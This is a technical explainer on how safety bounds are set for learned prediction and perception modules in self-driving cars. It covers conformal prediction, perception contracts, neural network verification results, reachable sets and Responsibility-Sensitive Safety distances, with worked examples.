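Suppose a module always forecasts that a vehicle will keep its current speed and direction, with speed capped at 70 m/s. Its output stays in range and is stable, since an error of 0.1 m/s in the measured speed shifts the four-second forecast by only 0.4 metres. Now suppose a bus travelling at 5 m/s brakes to a stop over two seconds. Four seconds after it began braking, it has moved 5 metres, but the module forecast 20. A robotaxi behind it would plan as if the bus were 15 metres further ahead than it is.

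Making a module more stable can make it less accurate. Bahari and colleagues add random noise to the input many times and take the median of the resulting forecasts. The more noise they add, the tighter the bound on the output. With unlimited noise, the module would make the same forecast for every input, so it would be perfectly stable but useless. They stress that their bound limits where the output can be, while conformal prediction, a statistical method, gives a region for the true outcome.

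Stability is more useful when combined with accuracy. If a forecast is within one metre of the truth, and a small measurement error can shift it by at most one metre, the shifted forecast is within two metres of the truth. Zhang and colleagues define label robustness as staying close to the truth under all small changes to the input. Bahari and colleagues found that one of their smoothed models forecast pedestrians' final positions with an average error of 1.14 metres, and that errors of up to 10 centimetres in the recorded track could raise this average to at most 2.07 metres.

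Both results require the true path, so they apply only to recorded cases. The same is true of *TrajRS* (2026), which certifies either that all of a module's forecasts stay within a set distance of the true path or that the best one does. A certificate for a bus in last month's recordings doesn't cover the bus now ahead of the car. Certifying only the best forecast also has the same weakness as the miss rate, since the planner can't tell which forecast is best.

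### From a bound to a safe path

An error bound gives the planner a region B for each road user and each moment of the forecast. The argument that this keeps the car safe has four premises:

1. The planner avoids every position in B.
2. Under conditions A, B contains the truth with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. A holds while the car is driving.
4. A path that avoids B exists.

Suppose that the planner does its job and the car still crashes because of a misprediction. Then either no path avoided B, or the road user was somewhere outside B. If the road user was outside B, either A had failed, or A held and this was one of the misses that δ allows. Adding up the probabilities gives

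P(crash through misprediction) ≤ δ + P(A fails) + P(no path avoids B).

The events can overlap, but then the sum only overstates the risk.

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, prove a version of this for a planner that keeps updating its path. The planner draws a circle of radius C around each forecast position ŷ and stays outside it by a safety distance ε. If the true position y is inside the circle, the distance from the car at x is

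‖x − y‖ ≥ ‖x − ŷ‖ − ‖ŷ − y‖ ≥ (C + ε) − C = ε.

With a radius of three metres and a safety distance of half a metre, the car stays at least 3.5 metres from the forecast position and therefore at least half a metre from the pedestrian. The proof assumes that the planner can find such a path at every step. It also assumes that the car's movements don't change how the pedestrians behave. This second assumption is one of the conditions in A and is often doubtful in traffic.

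The bound means little unless we know what δ covers. Lindemann and colleagues apply it to a whole trip, so they divide it equally among the time steps. In their driving simulation δ is 0.05, so a car that crossed one such intersection a minute could average three misses an hour without breaking the guarantee. Most would probably be harmless, because a pedestrian can stray away from the car as well as towards it, but three misses an hour is still far more than 10⁻⁸ crashes an hour.

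P(A fails) can also be either a frequency or a degree of doubt. If A includes "no dense fog", engineers can measure how often that assumption fails. If A includes "today's traffic resembles the recordings", that assumption may be false for a whole city at once, and P(A fails) then expresses how much the engineers doubt it.

The argument helps with a black box because none of the premises mentions the module's weights. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes the requirement on a learned component M as a contract. For every input i,

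A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)),

so whenever the assumptions A hold, the output must satisfy the guarantee G. He accepts that nobody can prove this for every input to a realistic system. He therefore asks for evidence that G holds with at least a set probability when A does.

Engineers can count how often the actual outcome falls inside the region, even when a bus might either stop or keep going and "Is the model right?" has no clear answer. The planner's developers can rely on the region without understanding the network. If the company retrains the network, it has to establish the region again, but it can keep its proof about the planner as long as the new regions leave room to drive. The region also protects against misplaced confidence. If it had included a stopped bus, a planner that respected it would have braked in San Francisco even if the forecast strongly favoured a moving bus.

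### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois has developed this kind of argument for perception. A perception contract gives, for each true state x of the car, a set M(x) of measurements that the perception module may report. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines the contract by two conditions. Conformance means that the module's output always lies in M(x) in every environment the contract covers. Correctness means that if the car is in a safe set of states R and the controller receives any measurement in M(x), the car's next state is also in R. If both conditions hold and the car starts in R, it stays in R.

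*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) built such a contract for a simulated Polaris GEM e2, a small electric vehicle. The car had to stay in its lane on a straight road, using a neural network called LaneNet to find the lane markings. The team worked backwards from the errors the steering controller could tolerate. They divided the car's possible positions and headings into up to 160 cells and estimated the network's typical measurement in each. An optimizer then searched for the smallest deviation from that measurement that would make the car stray further from its course. Any smaller deviation was safe, so this one set the cell's tolerance.

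They then replaced the network with the contract and used a program checker to verify the controller's code together with a simplified model of the car's motion. This proves that the modelled car keeps to its lane if every measurement satisfies the contract, but not that LaneNet's measurements satisfy it.

Hsieh and colleagues could only test that part, on simulated images by day and at dawn. In the best cells, over 90 percent of the network's outputs satisfied the contract, but in others few did. Some of the poor results are less worrying than they look, because when the car is already centered in its lane and pointing straight ahead, almost any measurement error makes it stray a little, so the tolerance shrinks to nearly zero. They warn against treating the match rate as a probability of safety, because they don't know how their test images relate to what a car would meet on the road.

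The Nautilus article overstates the result when it reports that the team managed to "prove the safety of lane-tracking capabilities for cars". In the same article, Mitra more carefully separates the proof that the system is safe within the bounds from a "statistical guarantee" on how well a given network meets them.

A contract of this kind starts from the true state, which a moving car doesn't know. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) use an inverse contract, which starts from a measurement and gives a set of states that contains the true one with high probability. A quadcopter using this set landed safely on a pad, while the baseline without it failed.

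Miao and colleagues apply the same idea to cruise control in CARLA, a driving simulator. A second network learns the set of true states that could have produced a measurement, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them, such as the shortest plausible distance to the car ahead. They tested 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect measurements, the car was safe in all of them. With learned perception alone, it was safe in the nine with clear skies and hit the car ahead or left its lane in the other 45. Acting on the riskiest state made 33 of those 45 safe. In the remaining 12, according to the logs, the true state had fallen outside the set, so premise 2 had failed. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time, which is much too low a rate for a car on the road.

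Contracts can also help find the conditions A. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses contracts to work out when an aircraft can safely touch down on a runway and when a drone can safely fly through a series of gates. The analysis also identified conditions that could make these systems unsafe, such as a low sun.

All of these contracts deal with quantities that already have a true value, such as the distance to the lane's centre. Better sensors could in principle shrink the set to almost nothing for these quantities, but not for a forecast. If the bus driver hasn't yet decided whether to let a cyclist pass, even a perfect prediction module has to output a region that covers both outcomes.

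### When the region fills the road

The regions can easily become too large for the planner to find a way around them. On a road with two 3.5-metre lanes, two cars that are each 2 metres wide pass 1.5 metres apart if both are in the middle of their lanes. If the region for the oncoming car allows a sideways error of more than 1.5 metres, the robotaxi can't pass without moving over.

Six circles with a radius of two metres, one around the end of each forecast path, would have contained the road user only about six times in seven, going by the miss rates on Argoverse 2. Such circles could already block an ordinary two-way road, and a δ of one in a billion would require far larger ones. Developers can save space by making the regions long and narrow, because it is usually harder to predict how far a car will get than which lane it will be in. But a smaller δ still means a larger B, which makes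 it more likely that no path exists.

Bahari and colleagues tested models that predict pedestrians' paths in crowds. The forecast for a pedestrian collided with someone else's actual path in 9 to 11 percent of cases, but the guaranteed bound contained another person in 49 to 57 percent, depending on the model. These bounds account for small errors in the input but don't cover pedestrians changing their minds.

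Lindemann and colleagues ran into the same problem in CARLA, where a car had to cross an intersection with four pedestrians. The planner couldn't find a path for all 30 seconds in advance because the regions for later moments were too large. They had it plan five seconds ahead and update its plan twice a second, which helps because near-term forecasts are more accurate. They also let the planner break the distance rule slightly when it had no other solution, because its simple model of the car didn't quite match the simulator.

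The car broke the safety limit in one of 100 runs, and the theorem allows five. This is weaker evidence for the theorem than the paper claims, because the theorem doesn't cover a planner that may break the distance rule, and one failure in 100 runs only rules out failure rates above about 4.7 percent.

Some of the width is unnecessary. In another of their tests, with a small robot, the regions were supposed to contain the pedestrians throughout at least 95 percent of trips, and they did so in 498 of 500. The calculation adds up the chances of a miss at each step as if no trip could have two. This overstates the chance that a trip has any miss, because a pedestrian who has left the forecast path is likely to stay off it and cause several.

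A planner can also keep the older regions when a new forecast arrives, as *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) proposes. If all the regions for a given moment contain the pedestrian, the pedestrian must be where they overlap, so the car only has to avoid the overlap. A new forecast can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it, so a path that was acceptable at one step remains acceptable at the next. The car still needs an acceptable path to begin with, and all the regions have to be right together, which is a stronger requirement than each being right on its own.

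A robot may stop when every way forward is blocked, which roboticists call the robot freezing problem. Stopping is a nuisance in a corridor but can be dangerous on a road, as when the Cruise car braked hard in the middle of its left turn in 2022. A planner that avoids every position in a wide region would probably brake like this more often, so the company would have fewer crashes from trusting bad forecasts but more from stopping unexpectedly.

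The drawbacks of caution depend on the situation. Miao and colleagues found that their correction added an average of only 2.8 percent to travel time in the scenarios it made safe. But their car was following another car in a lane, where it could always drop back a little. A robotaxi turning left across traffic has fewer safe places to wait.

The absence of a path doesn't have to lead to a crash either, because the car can usually slow down gently and wait for the next forecast. The inequality above counts every such case as a crash. A more realistic version would multiply P(no path avoids B) by the chance that the fallback, the manoeuvre that takes over when the planner has no acceptable path, ends in a collision. With a safer fallback, a company can use wider regions.

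### A region or a probability?

A planner that uses a region gives equal weight to every position inside it and ignores everything outside. Some researchers think a planner would do better with probabilities, as long as they are calibrated, meaning that outcomes given a probability of 0.2 happen 20 percent of the time. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) explains that someone who has calibrated forecasts and wants the best average result can do no better than to act as if the forecasts were correct.

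Suppose a crash does 1,000 units of harm, hard braking does one, and the bus ahead has a 0.005 probability of stopping suddenly. A planner with calibrated probabilities calculates that driving on would do 5 units of harm on average, so it brakes. A region with a δ of 0.01 may leave out the stopped bus, in which case a planner that relies on the region drives on. Now suppose instead that driving on has a 0.02 probability of causing a scrape that does 10 units of harm. Driving on would then do 0.2 units of harm on average, which is less than braking would do. But the region would normally include the scrape, so the planner that relies on the region brakes anyway.

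Kiyani and colleagues nevertheless prove that regions are suited to a different goal, which is to get the best result that can be guaranteed with probability 1 − δ. A well-designed region contains all the information needed for this goal, and the best rule is to choose the action whose worst outcome within the region is least bad. Their experiments are on medical diagnosis and recommendation systems. The goal suits driving poorly unless δ is tiny, because it ignores how bad the outcomes are in the remaining δ of cases.

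*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) accounts for the remaining outcomes by minimizing the expected loss under the worst probabilities that the coverage guarantee allows. In the bus example, the planner would have to assume a 0.01 chance of a crash, with a loss of 10 units, so it would brake. It would also brake on an empty-looking street under the same guarantee, because a δ of 0.01 never rules out a 0.01 chance of disaster. Braking would remain the automatic choice unless δ were below 0.001.

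The case for probabilities is sound if the module's probabilities are calibrated, but calibration is hard to establish for the rare outcomes that matter most. To check a probability of 0.005, engineers need thousands of forecasts with about that value, and to check one in a billion they would need billions. Regions with a very small δ need just as much data. Still, a region has to be right about only one frequency, while the probabilities have to be right at every level that could change the planner's decision. A planner that weighs probabilities would also rely on any misplaced confidence in the module's output, like that in Zoox's 2025 recall. With regions, engineers can set the size from the module's past errors and ignore how confident it was.

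## How are worst-case bounds computed?

A worst-case bound holds in every case that meets its assumptions, with no failure probability δ. Engineers can compute such a bound for the network by using its weights to work out which outputs it could produce. They can also bound where the road user could go, using physics and traffic rules instead of the network. Only the second bound gives the planner a region that contains the true outcome, and it fails if the road user exceeds the assumed limits.

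### Following intervals through a network

Interval propagation is the simplest way to bound a network's output. The engineer gives each input a range and works out, layer by layer, the range of every number that the network computes. Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

ReLU, a common step in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does h₂. The lower bound on y is therefore 0 − 2 = −2, and the upper bound is 1 − 0 = 1.

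The lower end is right, but y never rises above 0. h₁ is 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and then h₂ is also 1. Interval propagation treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on the same two inputs. The resulting range is too wide, but it is still a valid bound because it contains every possible output. In a deep network, the extra width from each layer carries into the next, and the final range is often too wide to be useful.

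### Straight lines and separate cases

Linear relaxation keeps track of the shared inputs by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then for any α from 0 to 1

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For h₁, l is −1 and u is 1, so the upper line is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. For h₂ no lines are necessary, because x₁ + x₂ is never negative and the ReLU changes nothing. Putting both into the formula for y gives

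y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 − (x₁ + x₂) = ½ − ½x₁ − (3/2)x₂ ≤ ½.

With α = 0, the lower line gives y ≥ −(x₁ + x₂) ≥ −2. The range has shrunk from [−2, 1] to [−2, 0.5].

Branch and bound removes the rest of the excess by treating the two halves of the ReLU as separate cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and y = −2x₂. If x₁ is smaller, then h₁ = 0 and y = −(x₁ + x₂). Both expressions stay within [−2, 0], which is the exact range.

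The work needed for an exact answer grows quickly, because every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative doubles the number of cases, and 30 such ReLUs produce more than a billion cases. Verification tools avoid most of this work by computing linear bounds for each case and splitting only the cases that the bounds leave undecided. If an engineer only needed to know that y stays below 0.6, the linear bounds would show it without any splitting.

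### What the tools can handle

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, compares these tools every year. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property of the output and a time limit. The tool has to prove the property for every input in the set or find an input that violates it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools again combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. These are some results of the winner, α,β-CROWN:

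| Network | Parameters | Set of inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, which classifies photographs | 138 million | Small changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 of 18 proved |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Every pixel value may change by 1/255 | 123 of 200 proved, the rest undecided |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Every pixel value may change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 units | 0 of 45 proved, 36 violated |
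| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to avoid each other | 13,000 each | Ranges of five flight measurements | 139 of 186 proved, 47 violated |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 is more than a thousand times larger than the vision transformers, yet the tool settled every problem on it and left 77 of the transformer problems open. Transformers use operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU is. The benchmark uses shallow, narrow transformers to make the problems easier for the tools, and the resulting networks classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. Many motion forecasters are also transformers, and they are much larger than these.

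The traffic-sign result is more worrying for driving. These networks recognize up to 96 percent of German signs in ordinary tests, but in 36 of 45 problems the tool found a slightly altered image that violated the property, and it could prove nothing about the other nine. The problems cover only three images per network, so this rate is a poor estimate of how often such errors would occur on a road.

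A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. These proofs are hard to check because the designers had removed the problems with known violations, which expose faulty tools. ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, had 94 such answers, and the winner had one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

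Rounding can cause errors even when a method is correct, because the mathematics usually assumes exact arithmetic while networks run on processors that round every number. On 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, the winner counted 34 proofs and 16 violations, but two other tools found 17 violations, so the tools must disagree about at least one problem. The organizers accept a violation within a tolerance of 0.0001 but do not treat it as refuting another tool's proof, which probably explains how both answers earned points.

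### Why a certificate doesn't cover the next scene

All of these tools need the network's weights, and engineers who have them must still choose the set of inputs to check. ACAS Xu has only five input variables, so a tool can cover wide ranges of all of them. A network that takes a picture or a detailed traffic scene has thousands, and the tools usually certify a small region around one recorded input. In MetaRoom, a benchmark that tests object recognition by indoor robots, the regions correspond to camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, much less than a robotaxi's camera moves between two frames. The winning tool proved 93 of 100 such properties.

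The car also could not compute a new certificate for each scene. A prediction module produces new forecasts every tenth of a second, whereas the organizers allowed an average of 20 minutes for each VGGNet16 problem and 100 seconds for each transformer problem.

Even in the scene it covers, a certificate bounds the module's output but not its prediction error, because the error depends on what the bus driver will do, and the weights contain no information about that.

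One of the competition's benchmarks partly gets around this for perception. Its designers trained a network to generate camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance, then attached a second network that estimates the distance from the image. Because the true distance is now an input, a tool can check whether the estimate stays close to it. α,β-CROWN proved that it does in eight of 21 problems and found violations in 12. Such a proof applies only to the generated images, which vary with the distance and four other numbers, while a real street varies in far more ways. The equivalent for forecasting would be a network that generates human driving, and any mistakes it made would carry over into the proof.

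### When the module only answers queries

A buyer without the weights can feed scenes into the module and record its forecasts, but no finite number of scenes gives a worst-case bound. For any list of tested scenes, there is another function that returns the same forecasts on all of them and an absurd forecast on some untested scene between them, and the buyer cannot tell from the records which function the module computes.

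A bound becomes possible if engineers assume a limit L on how fast the output can change:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L |x − x′|.

Suppose that f is the module's forecast of how far a bus will travel in the next four seconds, that only the bus's measured speed varies, from 0 to 20 m/s, and that the forecast changes by at most L = 4 metres for each 1 m/s change in speed. If the engineers query the module at every 0.1 m/s, every possible speed is within 0.05 m/s of one they have tried, so every forecast is within 0.2 metres of the nearest recorded one. This takes 201 queries. With ten inputs, each tested at 201 values, it would take 201¹⁰ queries, or about 10²³, and a real traffic scene has far more than ten inputs.

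The queries also can't establish L. The steepest change they find is only a lower bound on L, and a grid with steps of 0.1 m/s would miss a sudden jump between 7.31 and 7.32 m/s. L has to come from the network's weights, from a design that restricts how fast the output can change with the input, or from a supplier's guarantee.

The smoothing method that Bahari and colleagues applied to pedestrian forecasts is an exception, because engineers can bound the smoothed module's sensitivity through queries alone. This works because the random noise limits how quickly the distribution of forecasts can shift as the input changes. Engineers estimate that distribution from samples, so the bound is correct only with high probability.

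### Where could the bus go?

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) bounds the positions a road user could occupy instead of using a learned forecast. In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, Koschi and Althoff (2020) compute a reachable set, which contains every position the road user could occupy by a given time under stated limits on its motion.

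Suppose a bus is moving at 5 m/s. By default, Koschi and Althoff assume that a vehicle can accelerate or brake in any direction at up to 8 m/s². After t seconds, the centre of the bus must then lie in a circle whose own centre is 5t metres ahead and whose radius is

½ × 8 × t².

After three seconds, this circle reaches from 21 metres behind the starting point to 51 metres ahead of it. Other limits reduce this range, which is far too large on its own. A rule against reversing removes everything behind the point where the bus could first come to a stop, about 1.6 metres ahead. Engine power limits how far forward the bus can get, since in the model the maximum acceleration falls in proportion as speed rises above 7 m/s. The speed limit also restricts the distance, because the method assumes that nobody exceeds it by more than 20 percent. On a street with a limit of 50 km/h, the bus can then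 get at most about 39 metres ahead.

Further rules confine the bus to lanes that run in its direction, exclude turns tighter than its steering allows, and forbid it to cut in right in front of the robotaxi. The computer handles each rule separately, using a simple model to find a set that contains every movement obeying that rule. If the bus obeys all the rules, its movement must lie where these sets overlap. On a test car's processor, this computation took an average of about 10 milliseconds per planning cycle to cover all surrounding road users for the next two seconds.

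The bus might stop after 1.6 metres, the near end of the set, so a robotaxi behind it has to keep enough distance to stop too, even if it predicts, as a Cruise robotaxi did in San Francisco, that the bus will keep moving. The set is already 37 metres long after three seconds, and regions of that size can leave a planner with no path.

### A fallback for every plan

The group used these sets to build a check that works with any planner. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff explain that they check plans while the car drives because traffic situations differ too much for anyone to verify them all in advance. Pek writes that earlier methods of this kind were too slow for planners that update 20 times a second or more, gave no guarantee beyond the end of the plan, and often offered no alternative when a plan failed the check.

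In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) address these problems with a safety layer between the planner and the controls. The planner proposes a path, using whatever forecasts it has. The safety layer computes the reachable sets of the other road users, checks that the path stays clear of them, and looks for an emergency manoeuvre that could bring the car from that path to safety. If both steps succeed, the car follows the proposed path until the next check. Otherwise, it carries out the emergency manoeuvre from the last plan that passed.

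This keeps the car safe from one check to the next. A car that starts with a verified manoeuvre always has one, because it either gets a new one or uses the one it already has. The manoeuvre has to end somewhere the car can stay safely, or it only delays the danger. Pek and Althoff call such places invariably safe sets, meaning regions where a vehicle can remain safe for an unlimited time, and give a way to compute them in time proportional to the number of road users.

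The researchers tested the safety layer in simulation, on critical situations from recorded drives through Munich. The car executed only safe paths, even when its planner ignored all other road users. This tests the safety layer at least as severely as any faulty prediction module would. Althoff says in TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles* that the safety layer caused no loss of driving performance.

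Pek and colleagues conclude that their technique could drastically reduce the number of traffic accidents, but a simulation of selected situations can't show by how much. The guarantee covers only what they call legal safety, meaning that the car causes no accident as long as everyone else follows the traffic rules. In an interview with Tech Briefs, the researchers say that perception and control need separate safety arguments.

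### How much distance is enough?

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, make assumptions of the same kind but express them as safe distances. They work for Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its best-known formula gives the smallest safe gap to the car in front:

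d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c).

Here v is the speed of the following car and w is the speed of the car in front. The following car takes ρ seconds to respond and might accelerate at a rate of up to a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car in front brakes at a rate of at most c. The first two terms are the distance the following car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front. If d is negative, the required gap is zero.

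Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, about 34 mph. Let the response time be 0.5 seconds, the acceleration 3 m/s², the follower's braking 4 m/s² and the braking of the car in front 8 m/s². The follower then reaches 16.5 m/s before it brakes, and the gap has to be

d = 7.5 + 0.375 + 34.03 − 14.06 = 27.8 metres.

If the company assumes that the car in front brakes at no more than 6 m/s², that car needs 18.75 metres to stop instead of 14.06, and the required gap falls to 23.2 metres.

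*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a more recent check of the reasoning behind such distances, describes a proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that cars obeying RSS do not collide in the direction of travel. The proof makes an error in the mathematics unlikely, but it provides no evidence that real cars brake at 6 m/s² or less.

If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower has left 23.2 metres, then in the formula's worst case the follower needs 4.7 metres more than it has. It hits the stopped car at about 6 m/s (14 mph), even though it kept the supposedly safe distance.

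### Caution and traffic flow

A company could avoid this by always assuming the hardest braking any car can manage, but that requires longer gaps, which reduce the capacity of the road. If every car is five metres long and keeps a gap of 23.2 metres at 15 m/s, about 1,920 cars an hour can pass along a lane. With gaps of 27.8 metres, the number falls by 14 percent to about 1,640. Human drivers would probably also move into the longer gaps, and the robotaxi would have to fall back each time.

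The follower's own braking matters even more. If the company lets its car brake at 8 m/s² in an emergency instead of 4, the required gap behind a car that also brakes at 8 falls from 27.8 metres to 10.8. Passengers would dislike such a hard stop, a driver behind might not be able to match it, and the tyres might not grip well enough on a wet road. The company therefore has to know the road surface before it can claim the shorter gap.

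Physics limits how hard a car can brake, but choosing a lower limit is partly a decision about how people ought to drive. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) says RSS separates assertive driving, which is acceptable, from aggressive driving, which isn't, and calls both notions social because they depend on what a given society accepts. It also notes that RSS guarantees zero accidents only if all cars follow the rules.

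The same choice arises with reachable sets. In an early paper, *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) explicitly guarantee safety only with respect to the uncertainties and behaviours that they model. Althoff tried out the method on an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University.

### When people break the assumed limits

Koschi and Althoff measured how often their assumptions failed on real roads. In March 2019 they made four drives in a BMW between Unterschleißheim and Munich, each 17 kilometres long, and computed reachable sets for everyone around the car. These are the shares of cases in which they had to loosen a limit because a road user had apparently exceeded it:

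| Assumed limit | Share of cases beyond it |
|---|---|
| Vehicles accelerate or brake at no more than 8 m/s² | 0.03% |
| Vehicles drive at no more than 1.2 times the speed limit | 0.21% |
| Vehicles do not reverse | 2.01% |
| Pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s | 5.83% |
| Pedestrians accelerate at no more than 1 m/s² | 6.91% |
| Cyclists stay on the lanes that the map allows them | 31.07% |

They attribute most of these cases to measurement errors and incomplete maps, such as a map without a cycle lane. This is plausible, especially for the cyclists, but it doesn't help a planner that relies on the limits, because they were still wrong for the data it had. Some of the pedestrians probably did exceed the limit, since 2 m/s is a brisk walk and anyone jogging moves faster than that.

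Most of these cases were probably harmless, but a method whose assumptions fail in several percent of pedestrian cases is a worst-case method only in a limited sense.

Koschi and Althoff's method adjusts the limits for each road user as soon as the self-driving car observes a violation. In June 2022, a car approached Cruise's turning robotaxi at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane. The default settings would have assumed that the car could go no faster than 30 mph. Once the robotaxi had measured the car's speed, the method would have raised the limit to 42.5 mph and enlarged the car's reachable set. Similarly, the method stops applying the rule against reversing to a vehicle that moves backwards faster than 1 m/s, as it would have done for the pickup in Phoenix.

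This helps only with people who are already breaking a rule. If a pedestrian walks calmly along the kerb and then sprints into the road, the car detects the violation only once it has begun, and by then it may not have room to stop. Koschi and Althoff propose that the car then switch to reducing the force of the collision.

They also argue that a guarantee under these legal assumptions is better than none, which is a fair reply to anyone who rejects the method because people break rules. But a company that wants fewer crashes than human drivers must also consider crashes in which other people break the rules, since the usual comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. It can choose looser limits for pedestrians. Koschi and Althoff did this in a parking lot test with a car moving at 2 m/s, doubling the permitted pedestrian acceleration to 2 m/s². The car stopped for the pedestrian and drove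 on once he had walked away. At street speeds, the larger predicted sets that result from looser limits would cause more unnecessary braking.

On the public drives, the sets usually left room for a safe path. The authorities had not approved automatic driving, so the researchers planned the paths afterwards from the recordings and didn't test them in traffic. In a few situations, they found no safe path. In one of these, the system had no information about who had right of way, so it had to assume that an oncoming vehicle might turn across the robotaxi's lane.

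### People the car cannot see

Computing a reachable set requires a starting point, which the car doesn't have for a road user it can't see, such as a cyclist behind a parked lorry. Koschi and Althoff's method therefore places imaginary road users, called phantoms, wherever a lane crosses the edge of the visible area. It assumes that a phantom vehicle on a crossing road may have any speed up to the assumed maximum, and that one ahead in the car's own lane is standing still. If a real vehicle then emerges, the phantom's reachable set already covers it.

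In a simulated intersection in Munich, the method created three phantom vehicles, two phantom cyclists and 24 static phantom obstacles. It created no phantom pedestrians, because the test map had layers only for vehicles and bicycles. Adding phantom pedestrians beside every parked van would force a robotaxi to drive very slowly on most city streets. Suppose a pedestrian could step out from behind a parked van 1.5 metres from the car's path. At 2 m/s, she would reach the path in 0.75 seconds. Even with no delay and braking at 8 m/s², a car can stop within that time only if it is travelling at 6 m/s (about 13 mph) or less.

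The public drives also did little to test the handling of hidden road users, because the researchers treated the visible area as a fixed rectangle of 100 by 60 metres and ignored anything that blocked the view inside it.

Phantoms also don't cover a pedestrian in plain view whom perception fails to detect. The method defines the visible area as the part of the road where the car is guaranteed to detect everyone. Its proof therefore depends on perception meeting this guarantee, but in practice perception also relies on learned networks.

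Some researchers have given up the guarantee to get smaller regions. In *Towards Safe and Reliable Autonomous Driving*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2024) train a network to draw an ellipse around each forecast position, with penalties for missing the vehicle and for the ellipse's size. On recorded and simulated traffic, the ellipses for three seconds ahead covered about 9 square metres on average, whereas the reachable set of the bus covers some 130 square metres of a 3.5-metre lane. But these ellipses contained the vehicle only 87.8 percent of the time, and those for four seconds ahead only 81.1 percent. Ellipses from a different forecaster, drawn at two standard deviations, contained it 91.9 percent of the time but covered more than six times the area.

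## How are statistical bounds computed without opening the module?

Shao and colleagues trained a network to draw ellipses around its forecasts, but training alone couldn't ensure that the ellipses would contain the vehicle as often as intended. Conformal prediction addresses this after training. Engineers measure how wrong the finished module was on recorded cases and make the region just large enough to cover most of those errors. They need only the module's inputs and outputs, so a carmaker can use the method on a module it bought and can't inspect. The bound allows a miss with probability δ, and a small δ requires a great deal of data.

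### Setting a radius from recorded errors

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, survey the method's uses in robotics and rely on its simplest form, split conformal prediction. The engineers split their recordings in two, using one part to train the module and keeping K other cases, the calibration data, to set the bound. To get a region for where a bus will be in three seconds, they would proceed as follows:

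1. Freeze the module, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run it on the K calibration cases and record each error, the distance between the forecast position and the true one.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the error ranked ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ as the radius C, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
5. On the road, draw a circle of radius C around each new forecast.

Suppose there are nine calibration cases, with errors of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.9, 2.4 and 6 metres, and δ is 0.2. The rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the radius is the eighth smallest error, 2.4 metres. With 999 cases and a δ of 0.01, the rank is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the radius is the 990th smallest error, and nine errors are larger.

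The calibration cases must be separate from the training data. Networks usually do better on cases they have already seen, so calibrating on those cases would make the radius too small. After retraining the module, the company has to calibrate it again, but it can reuse the same recordings if it has kept them out of the training. Full conformal prediction uses all the data for both training and calibration, but it would require training a new network for every possible outcome, which is infeasible for a large network.

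### Why the coverage doesn't depend on the model

The guarantee follows from ranking the new case's error together with the 999 calibration errors, from smallest to largest. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order, the new error is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 990 in 1,000 chance of being among the 990 smallest. If it were larger than C, the 990th smallest calibration error, at least 990 errors would be smaller, and it would rank 991st or later. The new error is therefore at most C with a probability of at least 99 percent.

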